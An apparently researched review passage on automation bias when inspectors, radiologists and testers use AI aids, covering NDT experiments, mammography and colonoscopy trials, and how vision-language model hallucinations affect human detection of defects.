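With an AI that flags half of the defects, the inspector does slightly worse than without it. With one that flags 90%, the inspector does much better. The break-even point comes from setting D equal to the unaided rate U:

s = (U − h0)/(h1 − h0) = 0.30/0.55 ≈ 0.55

Even at s = 0.90, the inspector does slightly worse than the AI alone. Out of every 100 defects, the inspector catches four that the AI missed but rejects 4.5 that it flagged. With these values of h1 and h0, the inspector does worse than the AI alone whenever the AI detects more than about 89% of defects.

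The same formula applies to Bertović's results. The software reported 33 of the 36 defects (s = 0.92), and the trainees kept 99% of those and found 42% of the rest. The formula gives 0.94, which matches the detection rate she measured. The unaided rate is missing, so we can't tell whether 0.94 was an improvement.

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students with an aid identified nearly all of the 18 faults it diagnosed correctly, and 57% of these students identified the one it got wrong. On average, they identified about 98% of the faults, compared with about 91% for students without an aid. The aid clearly misled people when it failed, but it was still worth having. If students had kept responding in the same way, the aid would have had to be wrong about more than a fifth of the faults to stop helping.

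Inspectors might respond differently depending on how reliable the AI is, however. In one experiment that Bertović reviews, people noticed fewer of an automated system's failures as it became more reliable. If that holds for inspectors, an AI that detects only half of the defects would make them search harder, and h0 would be above 0.40. At 0.60, the aided rate in the first row of the table would be 0.775 instead of 0.675, so the AI would help after all. In another experiment, people misused an aid about equally whether it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. A trial should measure h0 with the AI that inspectors will use, since a value from a better or worse AI could mislead.

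**Defects that the AI misses may be harder for everyone.** Only one of the five unaided inspectors in the second virtual round robin reported the flaw that the model missed, and that report may have been luck. A low h0 does not prove that the AI made the inspector careless. Suppose again that s is 0.90, that h0 is 0.40, and that the inspector's unaided rate is 70% overall. If the inspector alone would also find only 40% of the defects that the AI misses, the AI has done no harm on them. If the inspector alone would find 70% of them, the AI has caused 30% of them to go unreported, which is 3% of all defects. The aided rate is 0.895 in both cases, but better training or a better display could recover the 3% only in the second. To tell the cases apart, a trial has to compare h0 with the unaided rate on the same defects.

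The formula also leaves out false calls. An inspector who accepts every mark has an h1 of 1, the best possible value, but accepts every false mark too. The same arithmetic gives the false-call rate for sound welds. If the AI marks 5% of them, and the inspector reports 40% of the marked ones and 2% of the unmarked ones, the rate is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 3.9%. About half of these false calls come from the 5% of sound welds that the AI marked.

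### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the aid can be wrong, but this may not be enough. Manzey and colleagues told their students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses, yet 43% followed it when it was wrong. Bertović cites two other studies in which telling people that the aid could be wrong did not reduce automation bias enough.

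Letting people experience a failure worked better. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before (20.4%). The 95% interval for this difference is wide, roughly 3 to 29 percentage points. Students who had seen a failure also checked more of the necessary readings throughout (97.4% compared with 92.0%).

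The protection may wear off, though. When five correct diagnoses came before the final failure, none of the 22 students who had seen an earlier failure followed the wrong advice, compared with six of the 22 who had not. When 20 correct diagnoses came first, two students who had seen an earlier failure followed the wrong advice, compared with three who had not. These numbers are too small to show a decline, and the checking did not decline. But an analyst may read reactor data for years before the software misses a crack, so a single training session is unlikely to be enough. A plant could repeat the lesson by giving analysts training data that contains virtual flaws the aid does not mark.

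People also have to find out that the aid failed. In the life-support simulation, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students learned of the error within about a minute. Inspectors rarely get such feedback, and the missed indication at Shearon Harris was found only a year later. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's annotations of tables of emissions data, and the AI's accuracy on the first three screens did not affect how they handled the next seven.

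Making people accountable has had mixed results. In research that Bertović reviews, accountability changed how students used automation but had no such effect on professional pilots, possibly because pilots already feel responsible. In another study, feedback on individual performance eliminated social loafing. In one trial, experienced NDT inspectors feared consequences from their superiors, so they spent hours on an area they would normally inspect much faster. They returned to their usual pace after the researchers promised them anonymity. Accountability might make inspectors more thorough, but it could also make a trial overstate how well they perform in everyday work.

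Another remedy is second-reader use, in which the AI's marks appear only after the inspector has decided. This should keep h0 at the unaided rate if inspectors search as carefully as they would without the AI. In Bertović's first experiment with a supposed partner, people who expected someone to check their work did as well as people who thought they were alone. But that partner was human, and the students who checked transcripts did worse when they believed a reliable system was involved.

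Deciding before seeing the AI's marks also takes as long as an unaided inspection, and inspectors may defend their first answer and reject correct marks. Suppose an inspector alone finds 70% of defects, including 70% of those the AI misses, and the AI flags 90%. To match the detection rate of 0.895 achieved by seeing the marks from the start, the inspector would have to accept at least 72% of the correct marks on defects missed in the first reading. Accepting only half would give a rate of 0.835, which is still much better than 0.70.

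The design of the software may matter as much as the order of work. Students in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues did almost 98% of the necessary checks when a check took only two readings, but 91% when they also had to intervene in the system. An aid that shows the raw signal beside each mark would make checking easier. Limiting what the aid did made no clear difference to how many students followed it when it was wrong: 43% did when it only named the fault, 50% when it also recommended actions, and 36% when it carried out the actions after the student approved them.

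Software can also make it more work to disagree with an aid. When *Bias in the Loop* required people to supply a correction for every annotation they marked as wrong, they left more of the AI's errors in place, but also changed fewer correct annotations. Requiring inspectors to enter a new measurement for each result they reject could have a similar effect. In Bertović's experiment, it might have prevented some of the wrong sizes but let more of the planted errors through. In *Bias in the Loop*, people with more negative attitudes to AI corrected more, sometimes wrongly, and were more accurate overall. With a more accurate AI, the wrong corrections could outweigh the errors caught.

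Inspectors also need to keep the skills to notice when an aid is wrong. *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing*, a later talk by the same researcher (Bertovic, 2025), lists loss of skill among the main challenges of AI in the field. When Manzey and colleagues took the aid away, students still diagnosed faults as well as before. Those whose aid had also carried out the repairs had become slightly worse at stabilizing the system by hand, while the other groups had improved with practice. The experiment lasted two days, but inspectors could use an AI for years. Regular readings without the AI would keep them in practice and provide the unaided detection rate that the formula needs.

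## Evidence from medical image reading

Medicine has tested aided detection on a much larger scale than industry has. The Siemens experiment had 48 workers and 200 circuit boards, while the largest trial of AI in breast screening had more than 100,000 women. Doctors also learn about some of their misses. If a radiologist overlooks a cancer on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), the woman may notice a lump a year later, and the screening program can trace the diagnosis back to that image. Cancers diagnosed between two screenings are called interval cancers. Some had not started to grow at the last screening, so the count includes new disease as well as misses.

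### Readers whose aid missed the cancer

The first computer aids for mammography, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), put prompts on suspicious areas. In a British trial, 50 readers judged the same 180 cases with and without prompts, in random order and at least a week apart. The prompts made no significant difference to detection or to false calls (recalls of healthy women for more tests).

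In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers do when the program fails. An earlier trial had included only about 16 cancers that the program missed, so they gave 20 of that trial's readers a new set of 60 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The program had marked the right place on only 10 of the 30 cancers, and nobody warned the readers that it would do much worse than before.

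These readers recalled just 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge them without prompts.

| Program's output | Cancers | Recalled by readers with prompts | Recalled by readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Prompts only in other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| No prompt | 9 | 21% | 46% |
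| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The gap was widest where the program had marked nothing. After the researchers left out six cancers that were probably invisible on the films, readers with prompts recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without prompts.

Some of the gap probably comes from differences between the two groups of readers. The researchers planned the second study after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers with prompts did worse even on cancers that the program had marked correctly. They were also more reluctant to recall patients, making false calls on 10% of healthy cases compared with 14% for unaided readers. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for inspectors, unaided readers who became equally reluctant would detect about 60% of cancers instead of 68%, a drop that would account for half of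 the gap.

The original trial gives another reason for doubt. The program marked roughly 70% of the cancers in that trial correctly, put prompts only in the wrong place on 20%, and left 10% unmarked. If the losses in the table had applied to these cancers, prompts would have lowered detection by about 11 percentage points, but the trial found no significant change.

The program may have caused this reluctance. It placed about two prompts per case, most of them false, so a mammogram with none stood out. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers took the absence of prompts as a sign of health and sometimes dismissed an abnormality they had already noticed.

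Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided the problem of unequal groups by testing the same ten British screening readers twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Bertović's experiment lacked this comparison. The cancers were the same in both rounds, so case difficulty cannot explain the drop. But all ten readers used the AI in the second round, so the design cannot separate the AI's effect from anything else that changed in between.

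False calls fell as well. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median rate of correct decisions rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, on which the AI's marks scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it for recall when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

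An eye tracker recorded 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancer cases with the AI and 0.47 without it. This 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections. Some readers may have seen the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, whereas most of the extra misses in the chocolate experiments came from not looking at the fault. However, the fixation rate covers the whole case, so it is weak evidence of how long readers looked at the cancer itself.

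### Wrong advice and experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
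|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the study does not show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly without one. Grading a mammogram is also a different task from finding a defect. The closest industrial parallel is Palisades, where analysts saw the signal and accepted an earlier explanation of it.

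Experience helped in this study, and it helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with nine readers of brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without AI. Bertović's trainees may therefore have accepted more of the software's false calls than senior inspectors would have.

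Skilled readers may still be vulnerable when an aid leaves something out. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) examined how the effect of prompts in mammography varied among readers. According to a summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), prompts raised detection by 1.6 points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy cases and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. An industrial trial that reported only the average effect could miss a loss among its best inspectors.

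### From prompts to triage

The early aids also gave disappointing results in routine use. Roy and colleagues cite a population study by Fenton and others in which the area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with computer-aided detection and 0.919 without it. False prompts were part of the problem. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, which covered 315 cancers and 861 healthy cases, 64% of cases had at least one prompt. Readers were more likely to recall a healthy woman when the prompt was large, although the tissue under large prompts may also have looked more suspicious.

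Results with modern AI are much better. The best evidence comes from the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), whose final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between 2021 and 2022 the organizers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram.

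Lund University explains that the AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader.

Sorting examinations in this way, or triage, can do harm even if the first reader ignores the AI, because a low risk score removes the second reader, whereas a missing prompt does harm only if it changes what the reader does. Triage in MASAI was more cautious than the industrial screening described earlier, because a radiologist still read every mammogram in full, while an inspector in that kind of screening looks only at flagged regions.

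The table combines the final results with detection figures from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez (2026) reports in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
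| Healthy women correctly not recalled | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a modest increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 was just low enough to do so. The medical news site ecancer overstated this result when it reported that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%.

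Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the known total was about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening, but only 0.2 fewer were found afterwards. Some of the remaining difference is probably cancers that would be found at the control group's next screening, and some might be cancers that would never have harmed anyone. The trial did not measure how many were harmless, and finding harmless cancers raises the share found at screening just as finding dangerous ones does.

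MASAI cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of the sorting. Other programs have arranged the work differently:

- In Germany, radiologists with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number. This was routine use without random assignment, so other differences may have contributed.
- In a Spanish study that Allegretto describes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, no radiologist read the two-thirds of examinations that the AI scored as low risk. Detection rose by 15%, but so did recalls.
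- In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as a third reader whose results the two radiologists could not see. If its score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Three readers did better than two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

Hiding the AI's results, as in ScreenTrustCAD, prevents automation bias during the first reading. Showing them afterwards gives some of the same protection. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this with rare targets and found that people missed fewer overall when they searched before seeing the prompts, with little increase in false calls. When the prompt was correct, though, people who saw it second missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for people who saw it from the start, evidently because some stuck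 to their first answer.

Colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, provides a more direct test of prompting. One doctor does the search, with or without AI-drawn boxes on the live video. The usual measure is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Sánchez reviews two randomized trials in which this share rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. In the first, most of the gain came from adenomas smaller than 10 mm.

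### Why the trials and the experiments agree

The experiments' designers chose cases to measure what happens when the AI is wrong. The program missed two-thirds of the cancers in Alberdi and colleagues' set, and the suggestions were wrong for 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' main set. A screening trial includes women as they arrive for screening, so its result averages many cases in which the AI is right and a few in which it is wrong.

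Taib and colleagues' figures show how both results can hold. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, and readers' detection of those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did for the British readers. The overall loss is 3.2 points, and readers make up for it if the AI raises their detection of the cancers it flags by 3.6 points. In the researchers' test set, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%), so the loss would be 11.2 points and readers would need to gain about 17 points on the rest.

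A good average therefore doesn't rule out harm to a minority. In MASAI, the AI may have scored some women's cancers as low risk, and a single radiologist may then have missed them when a second reader would have caught them. The overall figures wouldn't reveal these misses if the gains elsewhere were large enough. In a plant, such misses could fall on one kind of flaw, such as fatigue cracks.

### Detection after the AI is gone

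Regular users of an AI may get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from four colonoscopy centers in Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after the centers introduced it. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding one were 0.69 times as high, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The study had no comparison group, so changes in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

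A Norwegian trial designed to test for this effect did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
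|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times those before it (interval 0.76 to 1.12). A fall as steep as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients and found that the inexperienced doctors kept little of their gain. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

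The two studies may also have measured different things. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm, which doctors who have come to rely on the AI's boxes might be most likely to overlook. The AI also had not changed what the experienced Norwegian doctors found while it was on, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

Training with AI might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later scored better on quality measures, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. The Norwegian doctors had used AI for only about 130 examinations each on average, whereas an analyst in a plant might use it daily for years.

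### What carries over to industrial inspection

Screening trials come closer than most laboratory experiments to the low prevalence found in industrial inspection. Fewer than one woman in 100 in MASAI had a known cancer, which is similar to one cracked tube in a reactor lid with 80 tubes. People miss more of what they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half of the cases by triage would only raise prevalence from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Stricter sorting would raise it more. If 10% of the cases contained 80% of the cancers, prevalence in that group would be eight times its original level, and radiologists might search those cases more alertly. Prevalence in the remaining cases would fall to about a fifth of its original level, and radiologists would be more likely to miss a cancer there.

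MASAI compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it, so its result applies best to a plant that already has two analysts read the same data and wants to replace most of the second readings. Many inspections have only one analyst, and the colonoscopy trials are a better guide for those. These trials also resemble manual ultrasonic testing, since the doctor moves the instrument and interprets the image at the same time.

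Industrial trials can't copy the follow-up used in breast screening. Interval cancers usually appear within two years, in a program that records every woman. The crack at Palisades grew for 12 years before it leaked, and real cracks are so rare that a plant might have none during a trial. Even with more than 100,000 women, the MASAI trial could not establish whether interval cancers had fallen. But engineers, unlike radiologists, can make flaws of known size or insert virtual ones, so they know exactly which of these an inspector missed.

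Weld flaws also differ from cancers. Screening programs produce hundreds of confirmed cancers on fairly standard X-ray images, so developers can train and test an AI on real examples of what it has to find. Weld inspections vary in probe, geometry and grain structure, and developers often have to train on artificial flaws. An AI for welds may therefore be wrong more often, or wrong in ways its developer has not seen. Inspectors' conditions would then be less like those of the screening trials and more like those of the experiments, in which people relied on an aid that kept missing things.

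## Vision-language models as inspection aids and the effect of their hallucinations

The aids in the screening trials gave radiologists scores and marks, whereas a vision-language model (VLM) gives an inspector sentences, such as "Crack about 12 mm long at the left edge of the weld, repair within 14 days." A hallucination is a statement that the image does not support. In this example, the crack may not exist, may be somewhere else or may need no repair, and the sentence would be equally fluent in each case.

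### From image to sentence

A VLM joins an image encoder, which converts a picture into numbers, to a language model. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, built one for chest X-rays. Its encoder divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and describes each cell with 1,024 numbers. These numbers serve as the start of a text, which the language model continues piece by piece with words that are likely given the image and the words so far. Dizaji and Azari's captioning system for NDT scans has the same design, with ResNet-50 as the encoder and GPT-2 as the language model.

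The X-ray model first predicts a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, and then generates an explanation for it. If the diagnosis is wrong, the explanation still supports it.

Shrinking an image can erase small defects before the image reaches the language model. In the wind turbine work behind *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation*, drones photograph blades at 5,280 by 2,970 pixels. An encoder that shrinks these photographs to 336 by 336 reduces a mark 15 pixels wide to about one pixel. Even on 640-pixel copies, the VLM GPT-4V found only 22% of the small defects, while a purpose-built detector found 85%. This gap is weak evidence about current models because GPT-4V is several generations old and the detector was trained on the same four categories.

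Training data is another weakness. According to *Beyond CLIP* (2026), the widely used model CLIP learned from 400 million examples to match pictures with text, but it often fails on manufactured parts because few of those examples showed defects.

Language models also tend to fill in every part of a report, even when they lack the information. In maintenance reports, which call for a cause, an urgency rating and a repair procedure, general-purpose models give wrong maintenance codes, wrong urgency ratings and procedures that don't exist. The wind turbine researchers used software to find the matching procedure in a library of 42 and add it to the model's instructions, which reduced the hallucination rate from 18% to 4%.

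No real reports paired with blade images were available for training, so another language model wrote 947 reports. A consultant checked 95 of these and rejected 17. If the unchecked reports were faulty at the same rate, about 150 faulty ones stayed in the training set.

### What each error can do to an inspector

| Hallucination | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Invented defect | A protrusion on a smooth part | A false call, or time lost looking for it |
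| Denied defect | "No chip on the rim" of a chipped bottle | A miss, because the inspector stops looking or doubts what is visible |
| Wrong location | A crack at the left edge that is really at the right | A search in the wrong place |
| Wrong severity | A deep dent rated minor | A late or unnecessary repair |
| Invented procedure | A repair instruction that no manual contains | The wrong repair, with detection unaffected |

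One report can combine several of these errors and still reach the right verdict. *MMR-AD* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly called a part abnormal but described a nonexistent copper protrusion and did not mention a severe cut. A benchmark that scores only the verdict would count this as a success. An inspector who looked for the protrusion and found none might dismiss the warning and pass the cut part. The developers of a competing model chose the example, so it shows that the error happens but not how often.

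A false denial of a defect can also mislead a second model that checks the first. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) tested three models on a photograph of a visibly chipped bottle, and each gave at least a 96.8% probability that it had a defect. Adding a sentence that denied the chip lowered the probability to 10.7% for one model and 17.6% for another, and both changed their answer to "no". The third stayed at 87.5%. The test used one bottle and no human participants, but a plant that has one model write descriptions and another review them should test for this effect.

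### How current models score

The best-known industrial test for VLMs is MMAD, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs of manufactured goods. In *Global Logic and Local Search* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 scored between 76.4% and 95.7% depending on the task and the set of images. Gemini 2.5 scored between 67.1% and 90.3%, and Gemini 3 did better on all twelve published scores. Qwen3-VL, a much smaller model with eight billion parameters, scored between 61.4% and 93.5%.

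*RobustMAD* (2026) argues that multiple-choice tests do not reflect the open questions inspectors ask. These tests also hide some hallucinations, since a model that has to pick from a list can't name a defect outside it.

*LDU-Bench* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images of defects in printed circuit patterns on chips. The models were fairly reliable at deciding whether a defect was present, but not consistently reliable at identifying its shape, location or cause.

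*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in 26 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It used computer-generated photographs like those workers take to document rooftop solar installations and car repairs, so the right answer was known for every image.

| Question | Average of 26 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the damage to the car? | 61% | 75% |
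| Is the bolt that holds the roof mount present? | 67% | 82% |
| Does a wire touch the roof? | 57% | 74% |
| Does the tape measure lean? | 55% | 82% |
| What length does the tape show, to within 1/8 inch? | 11% | 36% |

The models named the kind of damage correctly 89% of the time, and most did very well at reading labels. They had trouble with small parts, sizes and positions, which matter most in inspection reports. The bolt was present in every image used for the bolt question, so the wrong answers reported it missing. The models also called upright tape measures tilted 75% of the time.

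Perrault and colleagues suspected that a model might invent a defect to justify a verdict it had already given. They asked nine models again, this time putting the verdict last or leaving it out. The reported defects hardly changed for seven of the models, so these had misread the image. The two cheapest models reported fewer defects when they gave no verdict, one of them about half as many.

The models' rankings on the artificial images matched their rankings on real photographs for all three questions that the researchers could compare. But none of these benchmarks uses ultrasonic or X-ray scans of welds, which look much less like the pictures that general-purpose models train on.

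### When the VLM misleads a tester

The most detailed experiment on people using a VLM to look for visible defects comes from video game testing. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025) recruited 276 people online to find faults in game screenshots, such as missing textures, objects that pass through walls or overlapping buttons. GPT-4o described each scene and gave a verdict on its faults. In the researchers' own check, 87.5% of its descriptions and 97.1% of its verdicts were right.

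Each participant judged ten screenshots in each of four conditions, with or without the AI and with or without reference knowledge (the game's design documents and explanations of possible faults). A participant could earn ten points per screenshot, and the table shows the share of points earned.

| | Without reference knowledge | With reference knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 41.3% | 43.8% |
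| With AI | 62.7% | 64.4% |

The AI raised scores by about 21 points. Reference knowledge alone added 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. On subtle faults, scores rose from 36.6% to 54.7% with the AI, and to 62.3% with both the AI and reference knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues then separated the screenshots by what the AI had got wrong. The categories overlap.

| AI's output | No aid | AI | Knowledge | AI and knowledge |
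|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description and verdict right | 41.3% | 68.0% | 45.5% | 68.5% |
| Description wrong | 41.5% | 35.2% | 38.2% | 44.5% |
| Verdict wrong | 32.2% | 20.3% | 27.0% | 27.4% |
| Verdict wrong, description right | 37.0% | 51.7% | 25.5% | 54.6% |
| Verdict and description both wrong | 30.6% | 9.8% | 27.5% | 18.4% |
| Fault missed by the AI | 34.8% | 24.6% | 27.4% | 35.7% |
| Fault invented by the AI | 27.3% | 26.3% | 21.5% | 21.8% |

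When the AI was right, it raised scores by about 27 points, but only to 68%, so participants were still rejecting or misusing much of its correct output. When the description and the verdict were both wrong, scores fell from 30.6% to 9.8%. Participants can notice that a description doesn't match the picture, but they won't find a contradiction between a false description and the false verdict it supports.

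An accurate description seemed to protect people when the AI's verdict was wrong, as they scored 51.7% with the AI and 37.0% without it in these cases. But wrong verdicts usually came with wrong descriptions. In all four conditions, the score for all wrong verdicts is what one would get if three quarters of them also had a wrong description.

Reference knowledge helped most when the AI had missed a fault, bringing scores back to the unaided level. When the AI had both missed a fault and invented one, reference knowledge recovered less than half of the loss. It did not help when the AI had only invented a fault. These invented faults barely changed the scores, but scores had little room to fall because only 27% of unaided answers on these screens were right. About nine in ten screenshots contained a fault, so participants probably expected to find one in every screenshot.

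The figures for single error types are less certain than the overall gain. For screenshots with a wrong verdict and a right description, the two groups of results without AI differ by 11.5 points (37.0% and 25.5%), which suggests either large chance variation or misleading reference material. Some of that material was AI-generated. Each condition used a different 200 of the 800 test cases, so some conditions may have had harder cases than others. Participants went through the conditions in a fixed order, so they could have improved with practice. They spent only about nine seconds on each screenshot.

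### Language-model help with written requirements

In a more recent experiment, help from a language model appeared to make inspectors worse, but they were inspecting text, not images. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, asked 34 computer engineering students in Florence to check software requirements (written statements of what a program must do) for faults such as vague wording and contradictory numbers. Each student inspected one document with ChatGPT and another without it, a week apart, and half started with ChatGPT.

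The students' F1 detection scores, which fall with both misses and false calls, were about 8% lower with ChatGPT. The 95% intervals for the scores overlap, so the loss could be small or zero. Using ChatGPT did not save time or affect how well students judged the seriousness of the faults they found.

The students improved by 12% in the second session if they had started without ChatGPT, but by only 6 or 7% if they had started with it. Broccia and colleagues suggest that early use of ChatGPT slowed learning. With only two groups and two sessions, though, the experiment can't cleanly separate a difference in learning from an effect of ChatGPT.

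The study also doesn't show that hallucinations caused the loss. The researchers did not measure how often ChatGPT was wrong, and the students may have read less carefully. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 at the time, and newer models might give better advice.

### Drafts of imaging reports

Far more radiologists than any other kind of inspector have tested AI-written text, usually as a draft report to check and edit. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed 11,980 readings with AI drafts in routine care. They found that documentation was 15.5% more efficient and that accuracy, as rated by other radiologists, did not change.

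Some studies also found better reports. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting* describes a 2026 study in which AI-filled forms improved diagnostic accuracy on bedside X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reviews a study in which AI drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised the detection rate for one chest abnormality from 84.3% to 90.8%. That study's corresponding author worked for the developer. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts scored 4.36 for report quality, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own.

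None of these results shows what happens when a draft is wrong. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested this by planting one to three errors in the drafts for 10 of 20 chest CT scans. Three readers produced 30 reports from drafts and 29 from a standard template.

The 30 reports that began as drafts had about eight clinically significant errors in total, an average of 0.27 per report, compared with 0.38 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Roughly 15 of the drafts must have contained at least one planted error, so the readers corrected many of these errors, or some were too minor to count. The median time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the drafts. Three readers are too few to rule out real harm. Four of the researchers, including the senior author, worked part-time for a company that develops AI for radiology.

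The better an AI draft is, the less harm readers can do by trusting it. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found critical errors in 4.6% of AI reports and 3.0% of reports by other radiologists. At these rates, a hospital that signed every AI draft unread would raise its rate of reports with critical errors by only 1.6 percentage points. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* puts false-negative findings at 18.5% for AI reports and 17.8% for radiologists' reports. AI drafts of industrial reports may be worse, since developers have fewer real examples to train on.

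### Persuasive explanations

An AI can explain its verdict while inspectors still write their own reports. To test whether the form of the explanation matters, Kayser and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. Each participant got 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with an explanation in words and 20 with both.

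Text explanations made participants rely too much on the AI. Adding a heatmap reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful form of explanation. All participants received the AI's suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether any version of the assistance was better than no AI. Participants also only confirmed or rejected one named finding and did not search the image for others.

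Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, a factually poor explanation helped participants notice the mistake, while a factually good one misled them into agreeing. An explanation can be mostly accurate and still support the wrong conclusion, for example by describing a real shadow and attributing it to the wrong disease. The analysts at Palisades made the same kind of error when they attributed a real signal to geometry. Inspectors might find it very hard to contradict a VLM that described such a signal accurately and then attributed it to geometry.

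This seems to conflict with the game experiment, where people did well when the description was right and the verdict was wrong. But the studies made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared people with AI to people without it, while Kayser and colleagues compared suggestions with and without explanations. Also, unlike an explanation of a diagnosis, a description of a game scene doesn't give reasons for a verdict. This difference may be a reason to have a VLM describe an indication before it gives any opinion on the cause.

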